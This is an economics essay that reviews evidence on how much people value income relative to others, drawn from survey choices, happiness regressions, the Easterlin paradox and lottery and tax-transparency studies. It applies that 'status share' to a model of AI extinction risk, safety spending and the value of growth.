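Kniesner and Viscusi (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, examined the dispute using data on American workers. Studies of this kind estimate how pay varies with the risk of death on the job after allowing for other differences between workers.

Kniesner and Viscusi combined a large government survey of workers with death rates by industry and occupation. They added each worker's relative position to the usual wage equation, measured as the worker's wage rank either among all workers in the state or among those of the same sex. Doing so lowered the estimated value of a statistical life by 25 to 33 percent. They note that theories of relative position had predicted the opposite.

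The study can show whether leaving out rank distorts the usual estimates of the extra pay for danger. If dangerous jobs also tend to rank low in pay, and employers have to offer something extra to fill low-ranked jobs, an equation without rank would not separate the payment for low rank from the payment for danger. Kniesner and Viscusi found no sign that leaving out rank makes the usual estimates too low.

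The result is hard to interpret, though, because a worker's wage rank depends on the wage. Two workers with the same rank in the same state earn about the same, however dangerous their jobs are. Comparing workers of equal rank hides much of the extra pay that danger brings, so the estimated value of life would tend to fall even if no one cared about status.

The bigger limitation is that nobody in the wage data faced the choice Frank and Sunstein describe. They argue that people would pay more for safety if everyone else paid too, and never claimed that economists had measured the pay for danger wrongly. Even a perfect wage equation would give only U₁, while the correction depends on U₂, the effect of other people's consumption.

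If the lower estimates are right, they still change the calculation for AI because they lower v. A reduction of 25 to 33 percent lowers v from 6 to between 4 and 4.5, which raises the threshold for α in the main case from 0.40 to between 0.55 and 0.60. The factor 1 − α would remain, and it would have to be estimated from other evidence, such as surveys that ask people to choose between societies that differ in other people's incomes.

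### Safety spending that everyone pays for

Status matters in a similar way when a society spends money to make AI safer. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the danger. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI, which arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, even if the planner gives no weight to future generations. This would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different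 assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce.

Jones measures the cost of this spending by the value of a dollar to one person, as in the growth models. But if a tax lowers everyone's consumption together, nobody falls behind, and each dollar lowers utility by only 1 − α times as much. With a status share of 0.4 and the ratio form, the best share in the main case rises from 15.8 percent to about 22 percent of output. This is less than the two-thirds increase that dividing by 0.6 would give, because each further dollar removes less risk and leaves people with less to live on. The correction can also justify some spending where Jones would recommend none. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk,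 the first dollar would bring benefits worth about 60 percent of its cost to one person paying alone, so Jones's planner would spend nothing. At a status share above 0.4, the benefits would exceed the corrected cost. The correction requires that the people who pay mostly compare themselves with others who also pay, which a national tax would achieve better than voluntary donations.

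## Measuring the status share with survey choices

Economists estimate the status share by asking people to choose between imaginary societies. Frank and Sunstein offer two worlds with the same prices:

- World A: you earn $110,000 a year and others earn $200,000.
- World B: you earn $100,000 a year and others earn $85,000.

If only the goods matter, World A is better, because you could buy 10 percent more of everything. But Frank and Sunstein report that a substantial proportion of people choose World B.

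A fairly small status share is enough to explain that choice. In the difference form (c − αc̄), with incomes in thousands of dollars, a person is indifferent between the two worlds when

110 − 200α = 100 − 85α,

which gives α = 10/115, or about 0.09. In the ratio form (c/c̄^α), the person is indifferent when

α = ln(110/100) / ln(200/85),

or about 0.11. Anyone with a higher share prefers World B. Someone who gets 85 percent of the value of a raise from the things it buys would still choose World B, because a pay cut of 9 percent moves them from about half the average income to well above it.

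In 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway posed a choice that required giving up more income for higher standing. Respondents could have $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Choosing to earn more than others meant giving up half of one's income, so only people with a status share above 0.29 (difference form) or 0.33 (ratio form) should do it. About half did. Alpizar and colleagues report 48 percent, while Frank and Sunstein report 56 percent and add that law students in Chicago split roughly evenly on similar questions.

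### Finding the point of indifference

One such question shows only whether a person's share is above or below a certain value. To estimate the share, researchers repeat the question with different incomes until the person changes their answer. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, did this with Swedish students, who chose for an imaginary grandchild. In one choice, the grandchild could earn $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. Most students cared about relative income, but in most cases the grandchild's own income mattered too. The ratio form explained their answers better than the difference form. Alpizar and colleagues consider the Swedish results consistent with Solnick and Hemenway's even split, which would put the typical Swedish student's share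 at around one-third.

Alpizar and colleagues then used the same design with 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. In society A, the grandchild always earned the equivalent of $1,000 a month, and the average income was $1,200. In society B, the average was always $800, and the grandchild's income fell from $1,000 to $667 over seven questions. The table shows how far that income could fall before students switched to society A.

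| Lowest income accepted in society B | Status share, ratio form | Status share, difference form | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chose A every time) | below 0 | below 0 | 22% |
| $1,000 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.125 | 22% |
| $950 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 4% |
| $900 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 10% |
| $817 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 8% |
| $733 | 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 1% |
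| $700 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.83 | 2% |
| $667 | 1 or more | above 0.83 | 31% |

The average share is 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form. These figures leave out the 13.5 percent of students who switched to A and later switched back, a pattern that no fixed status share can explain.

Fewer than one student in five has a share near the average, between 0.25 and 0.75, and the 31 percent who chose society B every time account for about seven-tenths of the average share. Their last choice is hard to explain with the ratio form. The grandchild earns five-sixths of the average income in both societies, so by that measure these students gave up a third of the grandchild's income for no gain in relative standing. In the difference form they did gain, because the grandchild is $133 below the average income instead of $200.

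At the other extreme, 22 percent chose society A even when the grandchild would earn $1,000 in both. Taken literally, their answers mean they wanted other people to be richer. Some may have had no preference, since the questionnaire did not allow a tie.

Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students at both extremes used a shortcut, always picking the higher income or always picking the better relative position. This saves effort, and it may also appeal to students who want to see themselves as indifferent to status or as realistic about it. If some students did this, the true shares are less extreme than those in the table, though the average could be roughly right if the errors at the two ends offset each other.

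These choices also cannot reveal the curvature of utility (γ). They show which society a person prefers but not by how much, so the same ranking fits any γ.

### Cars, housing, leisure and safety

The same students answered similar questions about particular goods. For cars, they imagined that the grandchild's employer provided a car of a stated value, because people normally decide how much to spend on one. The last column leaves out students who gave the most positional answer for every good or the least positional answer for every good.

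| | Average share, ratio form | Average share, difference form | Ratio form, without uniform answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.45 | 0.40 | – |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Alpizar and colleagues prove that the status share for income is an average of the shares for all the things people buy, weighted by the fraction of an extra dollar that goes to each. Income should therefore fall between the most and least positional goods, as it does here.

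The figures for insurance and vacation are surprisingly high, and two features of the survey probably inflate them. The students answered only three questions about each good, and Alpizar and colleagues gave everyone below 0.25 a share of 0.05, so no good could have a measured status share of zero. The survey also gave students exact figures for other people's insurance and vacation, which they would rarely know in real life.

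Other surveys find less concern for rank in these areas. Solnick and Hemenway asked American students in 1998 whether they would rather have one week of vacation when others had none, or two weeks when others had four. Only 20 percent chose the single week, which anyone with a share above 0.25 in the difference form would prefer. About half of the Costa Rican students were above that level. The Swedish survey by Carlsson and colleagues, which used a representative sample, also found less concern for rank in leisure and car safety. Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, placed health and safety among the least positional items, according to extracts in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Mea Culpa*. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the two American surveys in France and got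 mostly similar results.

The corrected stopping rule also depends on the status share of safety. If that share is 0.41, the Costa Rican figure for insurance, and the status share of income is 0.45, growth loses only about 7 percent of its value relative to lives. If safety has no status share, growth loses 45 percent. The larger correction is more plausible because car safety and health are closer than insurance to what a person would lose in a catastrophe.

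The evidence on housing is less consistent. In *Levels and Subjects*, Mageli (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans, of whom 1,119 gave complete answers. Every question set the dividing line at a status share of one-third. For income, 43 percent of respondents chose to have less but be ahead of others, compared with 25 percent for house size and 22 percent for apartment size. The Costa Rican students had valued homes by price instead of floor area, which may explain part of the difference. But the American answers do not support the common view that housing is more positional than income.

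### Whether the answers measure status

Unlike the participants in the digital decal experiment, the respondents in these surveys don't give up real money, so their answers could overstate or understate the motive.

*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) tested whether these choices are related to how much people compare themselves with others, using a survey of 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022. Respondents who reported comparing themselves more were more likely to choose the better relative position for income, housing wealth, and their children's intelligence and grades. For leisure the link was weak, and it disappeared after adjusting for some other attitudes. This is good evidence that the income questions measure something related to status. But both the choices and the tendency to compare are self-reported, and the test cannot show whether α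 is 0.2 or 0.5.

Two unusual questions suggest how noisy the answers are. In the German survey, 16 percent preferred to owe more money if others owed even more, and their choices had no clear connection with how much they compared themselves with others. Some of them may have misread the question. Mageli asked about scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which matter mainly because colleges use them to compare applicants. Almost everyone should have preferred the score that beat the average, but only 55 percent did. Careless answers thus seem to make some things look more positional than they are and others less.

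#### Choosing for a grandchild

Researchers ask about an imaginary grandchild because people choosing for themselves may compare each option with their present income. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit their own envy, which would make the estimate of α too low. But someone choosing for a grandchild may be guessing what makes people in general happy.

Mageli tested this by randomly assigning respondents to choose for themselves or for a grandchild. For income, 39 percent chose the better relative position for themselves and 46 percent chose it for a grandchild. The assignment also affected answers about houses, but not clearly those about apartments, vacation or test scores. Even if the extra 7 percent had moved from a status share of 0 to 1, the average would have risen by only 0.07, so choosing for a grandchild cannot explain most of the Costa Rican estimate.

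#### Scarce goods and signals

People might want a high relative income for practical reasons, such as outbidding others for scarce goods. Survey designers try to exclude this by stating that prices are the same in both societies, but respondents may still think about who will get the house with the best view. Judge Richard Posner raised the related objection that relative pay carries information. If your boss pays you much less than someone who does similar work, something may be wrong. Frank and Sunstein agree, but reply that they are not proposing to equalize incomes.

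Their reply leaves open whether such concerns inflate the estimates of α. They do if α is supposed to measure only the value of comparison. For the growth calculation, though, they may belong in the correction, because these advantages also cancel when everyone's income doubles. An economist who uses a survey estimate of α should therefore not make a separate deduction for competition over scarce goods, since the estimate may already include some of it.

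#### Wanting to be equal

With only two societies to choose from, a person who dislikes inequality has no way of expressing it. Mageli added a third, in which the respondent had the lower income and everyone else had the same. In the version with the lowest incomes, the choices were:

- $2,000 a month where the average is $2,300
- $1,700 where the average is $1,400
- $1,700 where the average is $1,700.

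Across all versions of the income question, 32 percent chose the highest income, 43 percent chose to be ahead and 25 percent chose equality. Mageli counts only those who chose to be ahead as positional. But those who chose equality also gave up income, possibly to avoid being behind. Neither of the usual formulas allows for this, because in both, anyone who minds being behind also enjoys being ahead. If a quarter of people dislike being behind but gain nothing from being ahead, a single α describes them poorly, because raises would have status value for them only until they caught up.

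#### The comparison group

Most of the surveys ask about the average person in society, but people may care more about colleagues and friends. Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021), in *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, expected comparisons with friends and colleagues to produce more positional answers. Instead, across questions about income, work performance, beauty, strength and social media followers, more people chose to be ahead of an anonymous member of society than of a friend or colleague. People may be unwilling to say that they want to outdo their friends, so the result does not prove that strangers matter more. But it suggests that using the national average is not a serious mistake, which is convenient for studying growth that raises incomes across a whole country.

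### Does the share rise with income?

AI would make people much richer than the respondents in any of these surveys, so it matters whether α changes with income. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, think the evidence suggests that it rises but do not consider the matter settled. Mageli's experiment also suggests that α rises. When the incomes in the question were four times as high, the proportion choosing to be ahead rose from 40 to 45 percent, or by about 9 percentage points after adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

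In Costa Rica, however, students with richer parents cared less about status. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that these students may compare themselves with a wealthier group instead of the national average. In 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of income. Behringer and colleagues found some evidence that Germans dissatisfied with their income were more likely to choose the higher absolute income.

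Behringer and colleagues treat that last result as a distortion that makes income look less positional than it is, but it belongs in the growth calculation. People who need money for rent get more value from what a raise buys, so status makes up a smaller fraction of the total. If growth relieved that need, their status share would probably rise. None of these surveys followed the same people as they became richer, and none tested anything near the 55-fold rise in Jones's logarithmic case.

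### A range for income

The early estimates came mostly from classrooms and other easily recruited samples. Behringer and colleagues name Carlsson and colleagues' survey of 335 Swedes as an exception. The choice of students matters because in Costa Rica, students of economics, law and the social sciences cared more about status than students of technology and the natural sciences. The first group made up about 60 percent of the sample, so the average of 0.45 may be too high for the general population.

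The newer surveys have broader samples, but they ask each person only one question about income. German respondents chose between receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 and receiving €4,000 while others received €6,000. Choosing the lower income implies a status share above about 0.25, and 33 percent chose it. If all shares lie between 0 and 1, the German average could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50. In the American survey, 43 percent had shares above one-third, so the average could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.62.

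To narrow those ranges, we have to assume how far people are from the line. In the ratio form, the Costa Rican students above 0.25 had an average share of about 0.85, and those below it averaged about 0.02. If the Germans on each side of the line resemble those students, the German average is about 0.3. The same method gives about 0.4 for the Americans. Both figures are rough because the German questionnaire allowed people to state no preference and the American one included equality as an option.

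Estimates from national samples are therefore somewhat lower than those from students, but not close to zero. These samples are still mostly from rich countries, and research on comparison in low-income countries has found more mixed results. For rich countries, the surveys support an average status share for income of about 0.3 to 0.5. That range includes 0.4, the share at which the planner in Jones's main case refuses to start under the simple 1 − α rule.

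## Measuring the status share from life satisfaction and spending

Economists can also estimate the status share from large surveys that record people's incomes and ask how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents don't have to imagine another society. If people with the same income are less satisfied where others earn more, the size of the difference indicates how much comparison matters.

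Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, review this research. Most of the studies use a regression, a calculation that separates the influences of several factors on one outcome. The usual form is

satisfaction = β₁ × ln y + β₂ × ln(y/y*) + other influences,

where y is a person's own income and y* is reference income, the average income of their reference group. The other influences include age and working hours. β₁ measures the value of what income buys, and β₂ measures the value of relative standing. Because ln(y/y*) equals ln y − ln y*, own income has a total coefficient of β₁ + β₂ and reference income has a coefficient of −β₂. The status share is minus the ratio of these two coefficients:

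α = −(coefficient on reference income) / (coefficient on own income) = β₂/(β₁ + β₂).

If utility is logarithmic and comparison takes the ratio form, coefficients of 0.4 on own income and −0.1 on reference income give an α of 0.25.

### Richer neighbors

The best-known estimate comes from *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2005), a study of the United States. It used a survey that interviewed the same people in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched their answers to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbors were less happy. A rise in neighbors' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income, which puts α near 1. Interviewing people twice helped Luttmer rule out the possibility that unhappy people tend to live in rich areas.

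Several other studies found similar results. Clark and Andrew Oswald found in British data that workers' job satisfaction fell with the typical pay of similar workers about as much as it rose with their own. A Canadian study found that life satisfaction fell with the average income of the surrounding few streets about as much as it rose with household income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter?*, reported that people's own income and others' income had opposite effects of roughly equal size in the United States and West Germany.

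Clark and colleagues also describe a survey of 9,200 households in China that asked people whom they compared themselves with, so the researchers didn't have to guess. About 70 percent of the rural respondents named their own village. Relative income mattered at least twice as much as actual income, which implies an α of at least two-thirds. However, respondents rated their own standing in the village, and a gloomy person may underrate both their standing and their life.

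If α were as high as 0.9, Jones's planner would start using AI for 10 percent growth only if the yearly extinction risk were at most 0.17 percent, down from 1.7 percent. But these regressions have several weaknesses, some of which make α look too high.

One is the cost of living. Housing and services tend to cost more where neighbors earn more, so the same income buys less. That reduces satisfaction even if nobody cares about status. A national rise in real income would not have this effect, because real income is already adjusted for inflation.

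Surveys also measure income badly, which can bias the estimate of α in either direction. A single year's income may be unusually high or low, and it is a poor guide to what a household consumes. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.4 on own income and −0.2 on neighbors' income, so α is 0.5, and half of the measured variation in income among neighbors is noise. The estimated coefficient on own income then falls to 0.2. If the other coefficient stays at −0.2, α appears to be 1. But people in rich areas also tend to be richer than their survey answers suggest, so neighbors' income can stand in for the income that the survey missed. This could raise the coefficient on neighbors' income from −0.2 to as high as zero, making α appear to be 0. One British study tried to remove the noise by predicting graduates' incomes from the characteristics of their spouses, and the estimated effect of own income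 on job satisfaction doubled.

Other weaknesses make α look too low. Rich neighbors pay for better schools and parks through their taxes, which benefits everyone nearby. Their success may also show others what they can expect to earn. Ifcher and coauthors cite several studies in which others' income appears to both help and harm people, through different channels. A regression measures only the net effect, so if neighbors' income does 0.3 units of harm through comparison and 0.1 units of good through better schools, the coefficient will be −0.2.

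If the whole country grew richer, the benefit from better public services would remain, since a richer country can afford more of them. Other people's raises might not keep their value as a signal of one's own prospects. A junior lawyer who sees a senior colleague get a raise may expect one too, but that expectation is about the lawyer's own future income, which the growth model already includes.

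### When a whole country grows richer

National surveys that cover several decades come closer to what AI might do, because they record what happens when nearly everyone's income rises. In that case,

α = 1 − (effect when everyone's income rises) / (effect when one person's income rises).

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that average happiness had shown no lasting upward trend as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Later data showed a similar pattern. From 1973 to 2004, real income per person in the United States almost doubled while average happiness hardly changed. Life satisfaction also showed no obvious rise in Britain, France, Germany or the Netherlands. It did rise in Italy, the poorest of the five European countries that Clark and colleagues compare, from 2.67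 to 2.88 on a four-point scale.

If growth adds nothing to average life satisfaction and social comparison is the only reason, the status share α is 1. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) defend the finding that growth does not raise average satisfaction, and they regard social comparison as the main explanation.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, dispute the finding. Across many datasets, they found that satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as between individuals within a country, and that economic growth was associated with rising happiness over time. If a rise in everyone's income has the same effect on satisfaction as a rise in one person's, α is 0. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded more cautiously that relative income plays a "more limited role" than absolute income.

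Comparing countries gives weak evidence about growth, because Denmark differs from Nigeria in much more than income, so the argument has centered on changes over time. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) argues that many critics mistake the business cycle for a trend. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterward, so a short series can show a strong link with income even if neither boom nor bust has any lasting effect. Easterlin recommended using at least ten years of data, and preferably more. He and O'Connor also set apart 13 formerly communist countries because their surveys began after their economies had collapsed and so captured only the recovery. Across up to 123 countries, they found no meaningful link between long-run growth and long-run changes in happiness.

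#### A century for one point

O'Connor illustrates how weak the link is with the largest estimate from that study, under which an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Whether this implies a high status share depends on how much one person would gain from the same extra income.

*The Easterlin paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2024) estimates, from surveys in more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, that multiplying a person's income by about 2.7 (one unit of log income) raises their life satisfaction by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An extra 1 percent of growth a year for a century also multiplies income by about 2.7. By this estimate, a person who alone received that extra growth would gain 0.4 points, less than the one point in O'Connor's example.

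Taken literally, the two numbers give an α of 1 − 1/0.4, or −1.5, which would mean that people benefit from other people's growth, and that is hard to believe. The one-point figure is the largest of several estimates, the surveys differ, and the true national effect could be close to zero. But the comparison shows that a small effect of growth on happiness does not by itself imply a large status share, because extra income has a small effect on individuals too.

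This also makes the paradox difficult to test. If doubling one person's income adds about 0.28 points, then doubling everyone's should add 0.28 points if α is 0, about 0.17 if α is 0.4 and nothing if α is 1. Income in the United States took three decades to nearly double. Over that long, a change in the divorce rate or in the order of survey questions could easily hide a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

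#### The dispute since 2008

Researchers still disagree about what the long series show. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven examined 118 series from 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years, and found a considerable correlation between growth and changes in happiness. The length of the series makes this finding less vulnerable to the objection about short-term fluctuations.

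Researchers also disagree about whether growth improves well-being more in poor countries than in rich ones. In a summary for the Economics Observatory, Oparina and coauthors say that growth remains vital to well-being in low-income countries, while health, trust and social support may matter more in rich ones. O'Connor replies that long-run trends show no larger benefit from growth in poorer countries. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. In India, satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth.

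Status alone cannot explain Nigeria's decline, because satisfaction would have stayed level even if α were 1. Something else must have made people less satisfied, and it could also have hidden a real benefit from growth. Researchers have proposed that pollution, congestion and declining trust offset the gains in rich countries as well. But when Rafael Di Tella and Robert MacCulloch adjusted American and European data for life expectancy, pollution, crime, working hours, divorce and inequality, the paradox became worse, because most of these had improved along with income.

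The distribution of growth seems to matter. O'Connor cites research finding that satisfaction was more likely to rise with growth when inequality was stable or falling and people's trust in one another held up. If those results are right, they suggest that α is below 1, because everyone moves up together when growth comes with stable inequality. When inequality rises, many people fall behind the average, and a flat national trend in satisfaction may reflect their loss of relative position.

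Even national data may miss comparisons between countries. Clark and colleagues suggest that people take satisfaction in living in a country that is doing better than its neighbors. A country that outgrows the rest of Europe would gain from this, but if AI raised growth everywhere, no country would pull ahead. Studies that compare faster-growing countries with slower-growing ones would then overstate the value of worldwide growth.

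### Getting used to a higher income

Satisfaction could also stay flat because people get used to being richer, which psychologists call habituation or adaptation. In the regression above, y* would then be the person's own past income instead of other people's. A raise would feel good at first, but the feeling would fade as y* rose to match the new income.

There is substantial evidence that people adapt to higher incomes. In a study of about 8,000 West Germans from 1984 to 2000, the effect of a rise in income on life satisfaction after four years was 42 percent of its effect after one year. Dutch economists asked people what income they would call "good" or "sufficient" and found that when a household's income rose by $1, its answers rose by about 60 cents within roughly two years.

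Clark and colleagues combine habituation with status in a rough calculation. They take two-thirds of the value of income to be status, following the Chinese survey, and assume that 60 percent of the effect on an individual fades. If one person's raise is initially worth 100 units, the same raise for everyone is initially worth 33, and about 13 remain in the long run, which is small enough to explain a nearly flat national trend.

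The same numbers show how habituation can be mistaken for status. An economist who compared the 13 units with the initial 100 would conclude that α was 0.87. The right comparison is with the 40 units that remain in the long run when only one person gets a raise, which gives the original α of two-thirds. Even if nobody cared about status, the first comparison would give an α of 0.6.

Habituation may still make growth less valuable, but it should not enter α, because it affects a raise for one person as much as a raise for everyone. It needs no separate correction if workers who accept danger for higher pay expect the pleasure of extra money to fade, because the wages they demand already reflect this. Otherwise, those wages overstate the lasting value of money. Habituation also differs from status while growth continues. If people compare their income with what they earned over the past few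 years, they stay more satisfied as long as it keeps rising quickly, but no one's relative standing improves if all incomes grow at the same rate, however fast.

### When the top of the ladder moves

Many surveys ask people to place themselves on a ladder whose top step represents "the best possible life for you." In 1960, few Americans would have included cheap foreign travel or a cure for most childhood leukemia in that life. As living standards rise, people may picture a better life at the top and report the same step even though they are better off.

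Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for this by using surveys that asked people to rate both their present and their past lives. Suppose the average rating is 6 in two surveys five years apart, but people in the second survey rate their lives at the time of the first at 5.5. On the scale they now use, life has improved by half a point. With this kind of correction, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education.

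If they are right, the flat national trend is weak evidence about status, and α is probably well below 1. But the correction relies on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was. O'Connor points out that reported happiness can rise or fall for long periods, and has risen in most countries, so shifting scales don't necessarily keep it flat. But if scales shift faster where incomes grow faster, they could still hide a link between growth and happiness.

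It also matters whether people have only changed how they use the numbers or have come to expect more from life. Someone who reports a 6 instead of a 7 because they now interpret the question differently has lost nothing, but someone who no longer finds their home good enough is worse off. If they expect more because they have seen other people's homes, that loss is part of what α should measure.

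The same problem affects comparisons between neighborhoods, because people with rich neighbors may picture a grander life at the top of the scale. After checking other measures of well-being and behavior, Luttmer concluded that changes in how people define happiness did not explain the result.

### Lottery winners and public tax records

Lotteries and new information about incomes offer cleaner tests, because they change relative income, or people's knowledge of it, for reasons unrelated to personality. In the Dutch Postcode Lottery, every ticket holder in a randomly chosen postcode wins cash, and one also wins a BMW. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn et al., 2011) found that people who had not bought tickets spent more on cars if they lived next door to winners. It found no clear effect on anyone's happiness, including the winners', so we can't use its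 results to estimate what share of the happiness from money comes from status.

*Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (Sumit Agarwal, Vyacheslav Mikhed and Barry Scholnick, 2016) studied lottery winners in Canadian neighborhoods of about 13 households. Each additional 1,000 Canadian dollars in the prize raised later bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbors by 2.4 percent. Neighbors who went bankrupt after larger prizes owned more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles, but did not have more cash or larger pensions. This is what one would expect if they were trying to match spending they could see.

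These results are good evidence that people compare themselves with their neighbors, but they do not measure α. They show how much more a person wants to spend when others spend more, while α depends on how much worse off that person feels. The two can differ greatly. For example, with logarithmic utility and the ratio form, well-being is ln c − α ln c̄, so the value of another dollar of one's own consumption does not depend on what others consume. In that case, nobody would change their spending because a neighbor had become richer, even if α were 0.9.

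An experiment on pay disclosure comes closer to measuring the loss. In *Inequality at Work*, David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Learning about the website made employees paid below the median for their department and type of job less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to look for a new job. It did not make those above the median more satisfied. This suggests that people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. If so, α will be higher for people with below-average incomes.

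Norway provided a larger test in 2001, when its tax records became easy to search online, letting people look up the incomes of neighbors and acquaintances. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

The Norwegian result gives a rough minimum for α. The change did not alter what anyone's income could buy, so the wider gap presumably came from comparison. If the happiness gap grew from 100 units to 129, at least 29 of the 129 units, or 22 percent, came from status. For life satisfaction the figure is 17 percent. The true shares were probably higher, because Norwegians could already see one another's houses and cars before 2001. Part of the effect may have come from people treating their richer acquaintances with more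 respect, but that advantage also cancels when everyone's income rises together.

### A range for everyone growing richer together

In a 2008 paper on taxes and public goods, the economists Ronald Wendner and Lawrence Goulder argued from existing evidence that α lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The table compares their range with the others.

| Evidence | Status share (α) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
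| Choices between imaginary societies | 0.3 to 0.5 | No real money at stake |
| Income of neighbors and similar workers | about 0.7 to 1 | Local prices and poorly measured income |
| National trends | below 0 to 1 | Small effects, shifting scales and other changes over time |
| Norwegian tax records | at least about 0.2 | Gives only a minimum |
| Wendner and Goulder | 0.2 to 0.4 | A judgment based on older studies |

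National trends are the only evidence in the table that directly records many people growing richer together, but they are too imprecise to determine the status share. The neighbor studies are more precise, but they measure what happens when one area is richer than another. Their results apply to national growth only if falling behind the neighbors hurts as much when the whole country gets richer as when only the neighborhood does. The survey choices have the advantage of describing income in society as a whole, and people answer by weighing what they would give up.

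That last feature makes them a better match for Jones's model, in which the value of a year of life comes from workers' choices. Using satisfaction scores would change that value too. Suppose a person rates their life at 7 out of 10, and a score of 0 is as bad as being dead. If one unit of log income adds 0.4 points, a year of life is worth 7/0.4, or 17.5, years of income, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. At that value, the planner in Jones's main case would not start using AI even if α were 0. Taking α from satisfaction data and the value of life from wages combines two measures of welfare that give different weights to money.

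A reasonable working range for α is therefore 0.2 to 0.5. The Norwegian study supports the lower end and the survey choices support the upper end. Values above 0.5 remain possible because many of the satisfaction studies find them, but problems with prices and income data make it unwise to take those estimates at face value. Like the survey range, the working range includes the threshold of 0.4 in Jones's main case.

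## Large jumps in income, where the correction can change sign

The correction for a small gain depends only on α and the value of the next dollar, but for a large gain it also depends on how fast further dollars lose value when everyone gets richer together. Economists have several formulas for how people compare themselves with others, and these give the same correction for small gains but can give completely different ones for large gains.

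In the table, people start with a status share of 0.3 and an individual γ of 2, which is the curvature when one person's consumption changes and everyone else's stays the same. Everyone's consumption then rises permanently, in a single step. Each figure is the value of that rise as a percentage of its value if nobody cared about status.

| Rise in everyone's consumption | Ratio form | Difference form | Separate status term |
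|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Twofold | 77% | 85% | 62% |
| Tenfold | 89% | 117% | 52% |
| Infinite | 100% | 175% | 49% |

### Three formulas for comparison

When everyone consumes the same amount, the ratio form, c/c̄^α, becomes c^(1−α). With α = 0.3, doubling everyone's consumption benefits each person as much as multiplying only their own consumption by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. The status share stays at 0.3 however rich people become.

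The difference form, c − αc̄, becomes (1 − α) × c when everyone consumes the same amount, so the status share is again constant. Here αc̄ acts as a minimum that people must exceed before they enjoy any consumption, and it rises when others consume more. The usual utility functions don't work for anyone who consumes less than α times the average. With α = 0.5, the formula cannot describe people who consume less than half the average, which is a serious drawback in an unequal society.

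Status can also enter as a separate term, as in

u(c) + b × ln(c/c̄),

where b measures how much people care about status. When everyone is equal, the logarithm is zero and only u(c) remains. With this formula, α usually rises with income. If the curvature of u is above 1, another 1 percent of goods adds less and less to well-being as people get richer, while getting 1 percent ahead of others always adds the same amount. In the example above, α rises from 0.3 to 0.54 when everyone's consumption doubles and to 0.92 when it rises tenfold. Only if u is logarithmic does α stay constant.

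### Individual and social curvature

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner distinguish individual γ from social γ, the curvature when everyone's consumption changes together. Social γ describes how cautious someone would be when choosing a gamble for their whole generation.

The difference form shows most clearly why the two can differ. Take a person who consumes $40,000 in a society where the average is also $40,000, and let α be 0.5. Subtracting α times the average, or $20,000, leaves the person $20,000 to enjoy. If this person alone loses 10 percent of their consumption, the remainder falls to $16,000, a drop of 20 percent. If everyone loses 10 percent, the amount subtracted also falls, to $18,000, so the remainder falls only to $18,000, a drop of 10 percent.

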